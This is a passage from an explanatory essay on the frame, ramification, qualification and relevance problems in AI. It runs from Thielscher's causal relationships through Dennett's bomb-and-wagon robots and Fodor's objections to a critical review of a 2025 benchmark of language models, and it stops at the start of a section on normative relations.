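Thielscher's method reaches the same result in steps. The program applies the direct effect first and treats the outcome as an intermediate state, which may violate a constraint. It then repairs this state with *causal relationships*, which link one change to another:

sw₁ causes light if sw₂
sw₂ causes light if sw₁
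¬sw₁ causes ¬light
¬sw₂ causes ¬light

Closing switch 1 produces an intermediate state with both switches closed and the lamp off. The first relationship then turns the lamp on, which satisfies the constraint, and the program stops. In a longer chain, each change can trigger further relationships.

The program also has to remember which changes have occurred. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both stay closed. Closing either one while the other is closed leads to the same intermediate state, with both closed. The switch that was closed first should then spring open, but the program can't tell which one that was from the intermediate state alone.

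To show how this reduces the number of laws, Thielscher imagines a main switch that feeds n small circuits, each with its own switch and lamp. In his STRIPS-like notation, describing the main switch's effects for every combination of the other switches takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten lamps, while the same example needs only 4n causal relationships, or 40. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, since effect axioms with conditions would also number about 40. The greater advantage is that causal relationships don't mention actions. If someone later adds a timer that closes the main switch, they have to state only that direct effect, because the existing causal relationships already describe how the switch affects the lamps.

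Causal rules can also rescue Reiter's method, which did not allow for state constraints. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes a system that takes rules for deriving new effects from old ones and translates them into successor state axioms. If the only actions are opening and closing the switches, the axiom for the lamp could be

light(do(a, s)) ↔ [ a = close(1) ∧ sw₂(s) ] ∨ [ a = close(2) ∧ sw₁(s) ] ∨ [ light(s) ∧ a ≠ open(1) ∧ a ≠ open(2) ]

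The indirect effect is now an ordinary entry on the list of causes, but a program has put it there.

### Where the direction comes from

Thielscher gave a procedure for generating causal relationships from the constraints, so that designers wouldn't have to write every one by hand. The designer must also supply *influence information*, a list of pairs of fluents in which a change in the first might affect the second. For the lamp, the pairs are (sw₁, light) and (sw₂, light).

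The procedure first splits the constraint into three statements joined by "or":

¬sw₁ ∨ ¬sw₂ ∨ light
sw₁ ∨ ¬light
sw₂ ∨ ¬light

If a change makes one of these statements false, a change to another fluent in the same statement can make it true again. This gives six possible relationships for the first statement and two for each of the others. The influence information rules out six of the ten and leaves the four listed above. One of the six is "sw₁ causes ¬sw₂ if ¬light", which would make switch 2 jump open.

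The procedure rejects that relationship only because the designer did not list switch 1 as an influence on switch 2. So the direction of causation still comes from a person who knows how the circuit works. The procedure saves that person the work of combining this knowledge with the constraints.

### Constraints that rule out an action

Sometimes a constraint should make an action impossible instead of giving it another effect. In a version of the shooting problem, the victim is a turkey, and the constraint is that anything that walks is alive. Shooting the turkey while it is walking should also make it stop walking, which is an indirect effect. If the turkey is already dead, the same constraint should make it impossible to entice it to walk, but under minimal change the enticement succeeds and brings the turkey back to life.

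McCain and Turner avoid this with the rule ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking. If someone entices a dead turkey to walk, no possible next state passes their test. The turkey can't be alive in that state because nothing has caused it to come alive, and it can't be dead because under the rule a dead turkey isn't walking. They conclude that nobody can perform an action that implies a change it does not cause. Being alive is therefore a precondition of the enticement, although nobody listed it.

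In their other example, adapted from Lin and Reiter, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree works like the constraint on the lamp, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. McCain and Turner instead write the decree as a rule that derives a contradiction from both blocks being yellow. Rules of this form can only exclude next states, so painting the first block yellow becomes impossible.

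The decree has the same logical content either way, so the designer has to know which form is appropriate. The example also uses "impossible" loosely, since a decree does not stop anyone who has a brush and yellow paint. A program with this rule cannot represent somebody breaking the decree.

### Seven ways for a telephone call to fail

Preconditions that follow from constraints are still strict, so an agent must establish them before it can conclude that an action will work. McCarthy and Hayes noticed in 1969 that this standard is too high for ordinary life. Their proof about the telephone assumed that p can look up q's number and then reach q at home by dialling it. They listed seven things that could go wrong:

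1. The page with q's number is missing from the book.
2. p is blind.
3. Somebody has deliberately inked out the number.
4. The telephone company made a mistake in the entry.
5. q got a telephone only recently.
6. The telephone system is out of order.
7. Something suddenly incapacitates q.

One could add a condition to the axioms to exclude each of these. But McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that people can think of as many further difficulties as they like, so excluding them one by one is impractical. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem. His best-known example is crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and so on. (Moral rules have open-ended exceptions of a similar kind.)

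Non-effects involve only actions and fluents that the designer has already named, but the exceptions to an action can involve things for which the designer has no fluent. For example, a designer writing axioms about telephones would not start with a predicate for inked-out numbers.

Even a complete list of preconditions would be of little use if the agent had to check them all. Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) discusses the standard example of a potato in a car's tail pipe, which prevents the engine from starting. If the absence of a potato were a strict precondition, a driver would have to inspect the pipe before every journey, and someone could still put a potato in while the driver walked to the front seat.

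### Acting without checking

McCarthy and Hayes proposed the three new operators *normally*, *consistent* and *probably*. The program may infer probably(φ) from normally(φ) and consistent(φ), where consistent(φ) means that φ does not conflict with the other sentences in the system. The axiom for dialling states only that if q is at home, p and q are normally in conversation after p dials q's number. The program can conclude that they will probably be in conversation unless it has, for instance, statements that the telephone system is broken and that nobody can hold a conversation over a broken system.

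McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were very tentative. One difficulty is that the ideas treat a conclusion as probable whenever each of its premises is probable. If 100 independent conditions each have a 99 per cent chance of being true, each is probably true, but the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. McCarthy and Hayes expected their system to sometimes derive both probably(φ) and probably(¬φ), and thought that this should trigger a search for the contradiction.

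Reiter's default rules have much the same structure, with M in place of *consistent*. A default for the car could be that if someone turns the key, and it is consistent to assume the engine starts, then it starts. The driver can act on this conclusion without checking for a potato, a flat battery or anything else. If the driver sees a potato in the pipe, the default no longer applies.

After the driver sees the potato, the default stops applying only if the premises entail that the engine will not start. For this, the driver must also know that a potato clogs the pipe and that an engine with a clogged pipe won't start. Without these two rules, the potato's presence is consistent with the engine starting, and the program still predicts that it will. A default rule frees the agent from checking for exceptions in advance, but to recognise an exception when it meets one, the agent still needs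 some knowledge of what can prevent the action.

Thielscher also showed that these defaults have their own version of the shooting problem. Suppose someone tries to put a potato into the tail pipe and then tries to start the car. Both actions are normally possible, though the potato might be too heavy to lift. We expect the potato to go in and the car not to start. But if we only minimize the number of actions that fail abnormally, the outcome where the potato is too heavy and the car starts ranks equally, because it also has only one failure.

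Thielscher's remedy treats "action a is abnormally impossible" as a fluent that is false at the start by default and afterwards persists or changes like any other. Putting a potato in the tail pipe clogs it, which makes starting the car impossible. Nothing causes the potato to be too heavy, so it goes in. Shoham's method, which prefers later abnormalities, also gives this result, but it fails when the outcome of an earlier action is uncertain. In Erik Sandewall's example, a car is parked in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder" and may or may not end up with a potato in its tail pipe. Shoham's method assumes that there is no potato because nobody can prove that there is one. Thielscher's method leaves open whether the car will start.

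The same axioms can help explain a failure. Suppose the designer has listed a clogged pipe, an empty tank, a low battery and engine trouble as the possible reasons a car doesn't start. If the car doesn't start and the driver knows that the pipe is clear and the tank is not empty, it follows that the battery is low or the engine has trouble.

Sometimes no listed reason explains a failure. The car might refuse to start, then start after the driver has only waited. Any listed obstacle would have persisted through the wait and made the second attempt fail too. Thielscher calls such a failure "miraculous", though he says it just proves our lack of omniscience. He has the program accept one only as a last resort.

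### Probabilities instead of exceptions

A natural alternative is to give each sentence a probability. People had already suggested this to McCarthy and Hayes, who agreed that a formalism would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events but had two objections to putting a probability on every sentence. First, it was unclear how to assign probabilities to sentences with quantifiers so that they match how convinced people are. For example, the chance that *every* telephone in a city works is close to zero, yet people rely on the generalisation that telephones work. Second, people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the probabilities, so a system that required these numbers could not use the knowledge people have.

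Later models assign probabilities to fewer things. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013; first published in 1996) combines the situation calculus with probability for a robot that fetches keys in an office building. The general rules are certain, and only particular events have probabilities, such as whether the robot's grip holds during one action. Under what Poole calls a stochastic frame axiom, the robot is carrying the key after an action if it was carrying it before, the action was neither picking it up nor putting it down, and the robot didn't accidentally drop it. If the robot had a 99 per cent chance of keeping hold of the key during each action, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of still holding it after 20 such actions.

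Poole's robot can attempt any action at any time, because it may be sure enough to try without knowing whether the preconditions hold. How sure it should be depends on what it could gain or lose. In his example, reaching the lab earns 1,000 points and falling down the stairs loses 1,000. The direct route to the lab door passes the stairs and uses 50 points of resources, while the safe route uses 70. If the rest of the plan is certain to work, the direct route is the better choice only if the chance of a fall is below about one per cent. A default that robots normally don't fall would not distinguish risks below that threshold from risks above it.

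This avoids the objection about quantifiers because the quantified rules have no probabilities, but it also means that the robot cannot be unsure of a general law. The objection about missing numbers still applies, although far fewer numbers are needed. A single number can also cover many exceptions that nobody has named. If one call in fifty fails, a caller can use that figure without knowing about torn pages or inked-out entries. But if the caller hears that a storm has brought down the lines, the figure is no longer right, and the caller needs a rule connecting storms with telephones to correct it.

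Poole keeps Reiter's completeness assumption and considers it an advantage that his model separates this assumption from the uncertainty. The rules and the listed chance events together determine everything that can happen in the model, so an event that the designer left out has a probability of zero.

### Compressing and discovering

Given the causes of change, the formal solutions to the frame problem replace thousands of frame axioms, which state non-effects, with a short text from which the same conclusions follow. Causal rules do something similar for indirect effects. But none of these methods can be used to find a cause that the designer left out. Thielscher notes in a footnote that one cannot expect to derive an indirect effect if nothing in the formalization hints at its existence.

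Suppose switch 1 also turns on a heater in the next room, but the designer doesn't know this. No constraint connects the heater with the switch, and the influence information does not include the pair. If the heater was off before someone closed switch 1, a program using any of these methods will prove that it is still off. With effect axioms alone, the program could not have proved anything about the heater, so solving the frame problem has led it to a false conclusion where it previously had none. If the designer has no fluent for the heater, the program won't draw the false conclusion, but it can't represent the change either.

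Observation can reveal that the axioms are missing something. Someone may find the heater hot, just as the driver may find that the car won't start. Such a finding contradicts the axioms, or forces the program to accept a miracle, but it does not identify the missing cause. Shanahan distinguishes deduction, which works out what is true from known events and known effects, from induction, which looks for general rules about the effects of actions to account for observed data. He counts some kinds of learning and scientific discovery as induction. Finding out that switch 1 controls the heater is also induction, and it requires trying the switch or tracing the wires.

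How much this matters depends on the domain. Engineers designed the wiring of the Space Shuttle's control system, so a program that reasons about it could start from a nearly complete list of causes. The designer of a household robot has no such list for the house, the people in it and the things they may bring home.

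## Deciding which facts are relevant

Even if the designer of a household robot obtained a complete list of causes for the house, the robot would still have to find the few stored facts relevant to its next action. Philosophers took up this difficulty in the late 1970s and also called it the frame problem, and the shared name has caused much confusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry traces the wider use of the term to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true to the world when it acts. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun a course of action. Neither question is about formal logic or non-effects in particular.

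The entry's example is a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. Its database holds the location of the cup, the colour of the teapot, the date, the room temperature and many other facts. The robot must update the cup's location, and also the location of any spoon that was resting in the cup. A simple robot could check its whole database after each action, but one with as much knowledge as a person could not do this every time it turned a motor.

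The *logical frame problem*, the original one, is how to state non-effects concisely. It affects even McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program, which does no searching. The *relevance problem* is how a reasoner finds the facts that matter without examining all the others, and it would remain even if the axioms were perfect.

### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known account of the relevance problem is Dennett's story, in *Cognitive Wheels*, about a robot called R1 and its two successors. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans the action PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t) and gets the battery out in time. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but did not infer that the bomb would come out with the battery.

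Dennett connects this failure with the assumption in STRIPS that nothing changes except what an action's description lists. A program with that assumption, he points out, could carry a plate to the table and leave the turkey that was on it in the kitchen. R1 had the fact it needed and did not use it. Its trouble is the ramification problem, and a causal rule that things on a wagon move with the wagon would repair it. (What an agent should take care not to change is a further question.)

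The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the implications of its plans, including their side effects. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

These two proofs waste time for different reasons. The colour of the walls is a non-effect, so a persistence assumption would have made that proof unnecessary. But the turning of the wheels is a real effect, so R1D1 could still try to prove it even if the logical frame problem were solved. R1D1 could have a flawless theory of action and still run out of time, because every action has countless true consequences and hardly any of them matter.

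The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room while the bomb ticks and tells its designers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant. R2D1 must derive and examine each implication before labelling it, so the labelling takes at least as long as R1D1's deductions. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky on why axioms about relevance would not help a deductive system. Because deduction is monotonic, the system would still produce all the unwanted theorems, along with statements about their irrelevance.

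Dennett's designers give up on deduction rather early, though. A planner that works backwards from its goal, as STRIPS does, would search for things that could destroy the battery, such as a bomb next to it, rather than start with the walls. So the story is evidence against unguided deduction more than against deduction in general. But working backwards is quick only if few things could destroy a battery, and in an ordinary house it could get wet, fall down the stairs, short-circuit against a spoon or be chewed by a dog.

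A robot that could correctly predict the effects of its actions would still have to work out which predictions matter. Dennett made this point against people who thought the frame problem was just the old problem of induction, which is how experience justifies expectations about the future. He imagined that R1D1 has solved that problem and knows the correct probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb. Dennett wrote that a "walking encyclopedia" will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs, unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

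McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, objected that this metaphor of a walking encyclopedia leaves out the mechanism, since knowledge alone doesn't produce action. The robot also needs a program that reasons from its knowledge to what it should do, as McCarthy had proposed in the 1950s. He added that no such program existed and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood, which comes close to granting Dennett's point.

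Dennett also argued that people must solve the problem somehow, since they can carry out everyday plans such as making a midnight snack. In his example, he plans a turkey sandwich and a beer, and the plan works. If someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise, he would have acted differently. Information about such things must therefore be able to affect what he does, yet he cannot have run through thousands of checks on the way to the fridge. People can't learn how they do this by introspection, because they don't notice themselves doing it.

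People also miss things they could have foreseen. Someone who has carefully planned how to get a piano upstairs may still discover a foreseeable obstacle halfway up. Dennett therefore asked only that a snack-making robot be surprised if the mayonnaise turns out to be concrete, which requires the robot to have expected something else.

### Whether anything can bear on anything

Fodor thought the problem was more fundamental than speed. In *The Modularity of Mind* he compared forming everyday beliefs to confirming scientific theories. Evidence for a theory in astronomy may come from optics or chemistry, and nobody can rule out a source in advance. Similarly, a neighbour's baking is normally irrelevant to whether there is milk in one's fridge, but it becomes relevant if the neighbour has a key and often borrows food.

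Fodor calls a mental process *informationally unencapsulated* if it can draw on information from any source. Vision is largely encapsulated, which is why a straight stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Fodor argued that belief formation is unencapsulated, so any limit a designer sets in advance on which facts to consider may exclude a relevant one. But without a limit, the reasoner seems to have no reason to stop considering more facts. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and he considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining unencapsulated processes as computation.

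Even if anything could be relevant, a reasoner need not consider everything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out, a search engine can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second, because it has an index and doesn't need to examine every page. The entry adds, however, that this does not solve the real difficulty. A person typed in those two words, and it is still unclear how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins, of all things, matter to its task.

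In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the comparison with science. He says Fodor takes as his standard what the whole scientific community has accomplished over millennia, which is very different from what common sense accomplishes. The supposed gap between human thinking and computational models may therefore be an illusion. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a reasoner find every relevant fact, since people don't do that either. But people do find enough relevant facts to make a sandwich or cross a road, and this also needs an explanation.

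The theory of *bounded rationality*, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, starts from the limits on a reasoner's time and memory. McDermott appealed to such limits in humans. A novice chess player often overlooks the consequences of a move, despite having all the information needed to derive them. If people jump to conclusions, a program may do so too. Fodor answered that this argument justifies limiting what a program considers but doesn't explain where to set the limit. A robot that considers only ten facts before it acts is bounded, but it will still bring out the bomb if it considers the wrong ten.

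Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, show how a reasoner with limited resources could at least know when to stop. They reject collecting everything relevant before starting to reason, because the relevant knowledge may be enormous or even infinite. They represent the reasoner's knowledge as a causal network, in which each variable has links from its immediate causes. Their method starts from the variable in question and goes back one layer of causes at a time, computing at each stage the lowest and highest values the answer could still have.

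One of their examples, which they take from earlier work, has a hidden state that is either on or off. From one step to the next it stays the same with probability 0.9, and at each step an instrument reads it correctly with probability 0.8. Suppose the instrument has read "on" at every step, back into an infinite past. How likely is the state to be on at the next step? Every past reading bears on the answer, so a reasoner that collected them all first would never finish. Going back step by step, however, gives these limits:

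| Steps back | Lowest possible probability of "on" | Highest possible probability of "on" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

After three steps, "on" is more likely than "off" whatever happened earlier. A reasoner that only needs to determine which is more likely can ignore those earlier events without examining them.

This answers Hamlet's problem for anyone who already has the network. But each link records a judgement that one thing bears directly on another, and the reasoner takes those judgements from whoever drew the links. If nobody drew a link between the neighbour's baking and the milk, the method will never connect the two.

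### Fridgeons and sleeping dogs

McDermott addressed the computational difficulty with the "sleeping dog" strategy of updating only what has changed, as STRIPS does. Most symbolic AI programs follow it in some form. The robot with the teacup updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It does not process facts about spoons, because its goal does not involve them.

The strategy takes little computation, and it would have saved R1D1 from proving anything about the walls. It also risks R1's mistake, since the program assumes the spoon, or the bomb, has stayed where it was unless something connects it with the action. The philosophical question is how a robot could tell that it has made all the necessary updates and can ignore the rest.

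Fodor also attacked the assumption behind the strategy, that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists when his fridge is running, so particles are fridgeons only when the fridge is on. Whenever he switches it on or off, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon or stops being one. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, then a trivial action changes an astronomical number of things.

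For logic, this is no difficulty. Shanahan, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, points out that one can represent the effect on fridgeons concisely. In the notation of the situation calculus, a single definition is enough:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(Fridge, s)

The program only has to store and update on(Fridge, s). Whether a particle is a fridgeon then follows from the definition, so nobody has to write frame or effect axioms about fridgeons. STRIPS treated derived formulas in a similar way.

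Shanahan agrees that a metaphysical question remains. The claim that most things stay the same is true only for some choices of properties, and it is unclear what principle excludes fridgeons. He compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as true of green things before some time t and of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", unless something favours the ordinary predicate.

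Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, replies that there is no need to invent strange properties. Location is a natural property, but the locations of elementary particles change even more often than fridgeons do. People leave these locations out of their plans because they are irrelevant to almost anything a person does. On this view, Fodor's question about the right properties becomes a question about which properties are relevant.

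The persistence assumption seems more modest than Fodor took it to be. Someone who writes axioms for a blocks world assumes persistence only for the fluents they list, not for most properties in the universe. They chose location and colour because these matter to the task and change only when something acts on the blocks. A robot that had to choose its own fluents would not have this help.

Several researchers who had worked on the logical problem thought none of this was their concern. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", and McDermott subtitled a 1987 paper *Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*. In his notes on Dennett, McCarthy proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem and finding a more descriptive one for the wider one. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that formalizing non-monotonic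 reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem, but he wrote this in February 1985, a year before Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem.

Dennett had apologised in advance for using the term "frame problem" for the broad problem, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding" in a letter to him. Dennett argued that if solving the narrow problem only moves the difficulty to another part of the broad one, the name should go to whichever part is hardest to solve.

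McCarthy has the better case about the name, because two problems with one name are easily confused. The claim that AI is free of the wider problem is harder to accept. McCarthy himself observed that programs like STRIPS work because someone has debugged the collection of facts they use. Adding more true facts may lead such a program to false conclusions. AI researchers called this brittleness, and it is what one would expect if the designers, not the programs, had been deciding which facts were relevant.

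### A regress of contexts

Rules for relevance are hard to write because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. When a robot takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If its task is to clean the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. Relevance also changes with the circumstances in Dennett's bomb example. Gryz points out that if the battery were on the floor, the robot could simply pick it up, and it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon. And if it were −100°C outside, cold enough to freeze the bomb, pulling out the wagon would be safe, so the robot's safety would depend on a temperature it had no reason to check.

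The rules would have to state which facts are relevant in each context, and the robot would have to recognise which context it is in. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, argued that this leads to a regress. The robot can recognise a context only by certain features, but to select and interpret those features it must also recognise a broader context. Gryz gives the example of a drawing in which people can recognise two dots as eyes only after they have seen that the drawing shows a face.

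Researchers in classical AI can reply that the regress must end somewhere, since people do recognise contexts, and can then look for the rules that end it. Dreyfus answers that AI's successes had been in narrow domains such as chess, where the set of possibly relevant facts is fixed in advance, whereas people cope with an open-ended and changing set of contexts.

Dreyfus agreed that the regress ends for people, but thought it ends in skill. Most everyday activity relies on knowing how to do things, which people learn with their bodies, through practice. According to Gryz, Dreyfus thought the frame problem came from the wrong model of intelligence and would disappear with a different one, so AI needs what Gryz calls its own Copernican revolution.

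In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that responded directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning about a stored description of them. Dreyfus objected that these robots avoided the problem because they responded only to fixed features of the environment. He preferred Walter Freeman's model, in which past experience shapes the patterns of activity a brain can settle into, and these patterns classify the possible responses. Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed dividing the work among many specialist processes that run in parallel. Each process determines what is relevant to its specialty, and a shared "global workspace" combines their contributions.

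In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay considers Dreyfus too hasty in concluding that AI must give up representations altogether. The regress argument does seem to prove less than that, because it is a problem for systems that need an explicit rule to recognise each context. A system with internal representations could learn to respond to contexts without such rules.

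### When nobody writes the axioms

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge quantity of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. Nobody gives it effect axioms, a list of fluents or rules for relevance. What it learns is spread over billions of numerical weights, which also determine how strongly each part of a prompt affects the answer. It does not have to derive each implication and label it irrelevant, so it need not fail the way R2D1 did.

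An agent's success at a task depends on both selecting the facts that matter and tracking which facts persist through a sequence of actions. These abilities are easily confused, but it is possible to have one without the other. STRIPS can carry ten thousand formulas through a long plan, but it has no means of selecting the ones a visitor would want to know about. A person watching a shell game knows that the pea's location matters, but loses track of it after a few moves.

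In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested something close to selecting relevant facts. Oka defines the frame problem as determining which information is relevant to a task and attributes this definition to McCarthy and Hayes, though it is much closer to Dennett's.

The test consists of one prompt, which asks the model to act as a guide in a city and lists ten things happening there, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, windows that suddenly start flashing in a distant building, a block of flats that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library. The model has to state which information affects the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. In a follow-up, there is construction on the way, the path near a café is closed, and the user wants to take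 a train to a museum after the library. The follow-up is well designed because it makes the delayed trains relevant, which they were not when the user was only walking to the library.

Oka tested twelve models, one in two versions, for a total of 13 conditions. Each model answered five times without seeing any examples. Answers could earn up to ten points on each of the rubric's six criteria, such as selecting relevant information, updating the model of the situation and explaining clearly, for a maximum of 60.

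| Model | Mean score | Lowest and highest of five trials |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 53.6 | 52, 56 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 47.0 | 43, 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 44.6 | 40, 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 41.0 | 38, 44 |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 28.0 | 28, 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (Meta) | 27.8 | 20, 33 |
| Phi-3, 8-bit version | 19.0 | 19, 19 |
| TinyLlama, v0.2 and v1.0 | 10.0 each | 10, 10 |
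| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0, 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0, 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0, 5 |
| Phi-1 (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0, 0 |

These results are out of date. The companies behind the four highest-scoring models have since replaced them with much stronger ones, and the other models were tiny even by 2025 standards.

GPT-4o scored the answers. It was also one of the models tested, and it placed itself second. Oka numbered the models so that GPT-4o would not see their names, and GPT-4o read all five answers from each model together. No one checked its scores against a person's. Oka acknowledges that the validity of using a single automated scorer still needs checking.

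The two versions of Phi-3 help show how reliable the scorer is. The 8-bit version stores the same weights with less precision. Oka describes the superficial content of their answers as identical, yet one received 28 points and the other 19. Oka suggests that small differences in wording or tone may have affected the scores. If so, style can change a score by nine points, which is more than the gap between any two neighbours among the top four models, so the order of those four means little. The gap of about 40 points between them and the smallest models is too large to explain this way, but some of those models scored zero because they gave no answer at all.

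The prompt also has no correct answer, because it includes no map to show whether the broken-down car or the dangerous building is near the route to the library. The scorer can judge only whether an answer sounds sensible. GPT-4o identified only one weakness in its own answers: they sometimes took account of the flashing windows and sometimes ignored them, and the prompt doesn't give enough information to tell which is right.

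More importantly, the task in the prompt is just what R2D1 was doing, going through a list and marking the items to ignore. With ten items this is quick. The problem Dennett and Fodor described arises earlier, when nobody has yet reduced the world to ten items. In the models' favour, a good answer needs some knowledge from outside the list. The prompt does not include the fact that a collapsing building can injure passers-by, and Claude, for example, consistently steered the user away from such dangers without anyone having written a rule about them.

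The test shows that in 2025 some models could answer one short prompt in a way that another model rated as sensible. Oka goes well beyond this result in concluding that certain models are beginning to have substantial capabilities on both of the classical problems in the study.

### Keeping track of what is still true

Oka's prompt barely tests persistence. To answer the follow-up well, a model has to assume that the dangerous building is still dangerous, but it is not given a sequence of actions or asked what is still true. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model could keep track of fifty moves in a blocks world.

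A test of that ability would describe an initial state, list a sequence of actions, and ask about particular fluents at the end. Unlike the library question, it would have correct answers that a STRIPS-style program can compute, so another language model would not have to judge the responses.

Such a test can still mislead if it reports only overall accuracy. If there are 200 fluents and each action changes two of them, at most 20 have new values after ten actions. A model that always answers "the same as at the start" is right about at least 180, or 90 per cent, without tracking anything. The test has to report results for changed and unchanged fluents separately. Some questions should also involve indirect effects, such as where the bomb is after someone has moved the wagon.

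The length of the sequence also matters, because a model that succeeds on short sequences of actions may still fail on long ones. Suppose a model updates its account of the situation correctly after 98 per cent of actions and never recovers from an error. It has about a 90 per cent chance of still being right after five actions, but only about a 36 per cent chance after fifty.

With a successor state axiom, a program can prove that a block keeps its colour through a million moves, provided that the listed causes are complete. A model that has only learned from examples can't provide such a proof, but it may have learned that a spoon travels with the cup it is in, which someone writing axioms can easily forget. The two approaches could be combined by having a language model write down the initial facts and the effects of each action, and an ordinary program carry the facts forward. The proof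 would then depend on the model's list being complete, which somebody would still have to check.

### What success would mean

If a language model did well on good tests of both abilities in a wide range of ordinary situations, there would be a strong case that it had solved the relevance problem. Dennett asked how to design a system that reliably ignores what it ought to ignore under many different circumstances, and the model would be such a system. Because language models are computer programs, their success would also refute Fodor's view that computation cannot account for unencapsulated thinking. It would be unfair to demand more, since nobody requires people to explain how they select relevant facts before accepting that they can.

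One could also argue that the model had avoided the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry formulates it as the question of how classical AI, using a set of sentence-like representations, can capture relevance that is open-ended and depends on context. A language model does not search a database of such sentences, so the question does not arise for it in this form. Dreyfus predicted more or less this outcome if researchers changed their model of intelligence, and Gryz suggested in 2013 that avoiding the problem might be the only way to overcome it. But the entry also mentions arguments that neural networks face the problem. A network has learned far more than it can use in any one answer, and something still has to determine which part of what it has learned affects the answer.

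In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) makes the best case that success would leave the problem unexplained. Her example is the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may be spoken or written, in any number of phrasings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. These cases have their meaning in common. But she argues that a computational process responds only to the formal features of its inputs, so it can imitate sensitivity to meaning only in restricted circumstances.

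As a prediction about behaviour, this has held up poorly, since language models readily handle invitations in almost any wording. Miracchi's point about explanation has held up better. She compares intelligence to the way an animal keeps its temperature steady, which depends on many mechanisms that compensate for one another and isn't the same as any one of them. Even a complete record of a network's calculations would not by itself explain why they add up to a sensible choice of facts. Miracchi is still optimistic that people will build agents that can make such choices, and she wants researchers to study how computation, body and environment together produce that ability.

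Dennett used the term *cognitive wheel* for a design that works but explains nothing about people. He chose it because wheels are an excellent way to get about, yet no large animal has them. He suspected that all the proposals of his time for dealing with the frame problem, including McCarthy's circumscription, were cognitive wheels. A language model could also be one.

Calling the problem "solved" would require much better evidence than a list of ten facts about a city. "Avoided" is accurate for the problem as classical AI posed it. "Unexplained" best fits Dennett's question of how anyone decides which facts are relevant, and the lack of an explanation also matters to people who only want a robot that works. If a set of axioms fails to connect the wagon with the bomb, the designer can find the gap by reading them. But a designer may see a learned model leave the bomb behind in every trial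 and still not know whether it would do the same with a sledge.

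## Representing duties and rights that change as agents act

Axioms that people can read are especially useful when agents deal with each other under a contract or a law, because the parties need to check who owes what to whom. But these axioms must also cover facts that no sensor can detect. A robot that watched Ann hand Ben £100 could not see whether the money was a loan or a gift.

A *normative relation* is a duty, claim, permission, power or similar relation that holds between agents under a body of rules. Agents create and end these relations by acting, so the relations behave like fluents. A description of how acts change them must therefore also account for all the relations that each act leaves unchanged.

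### Hohfeld's relations

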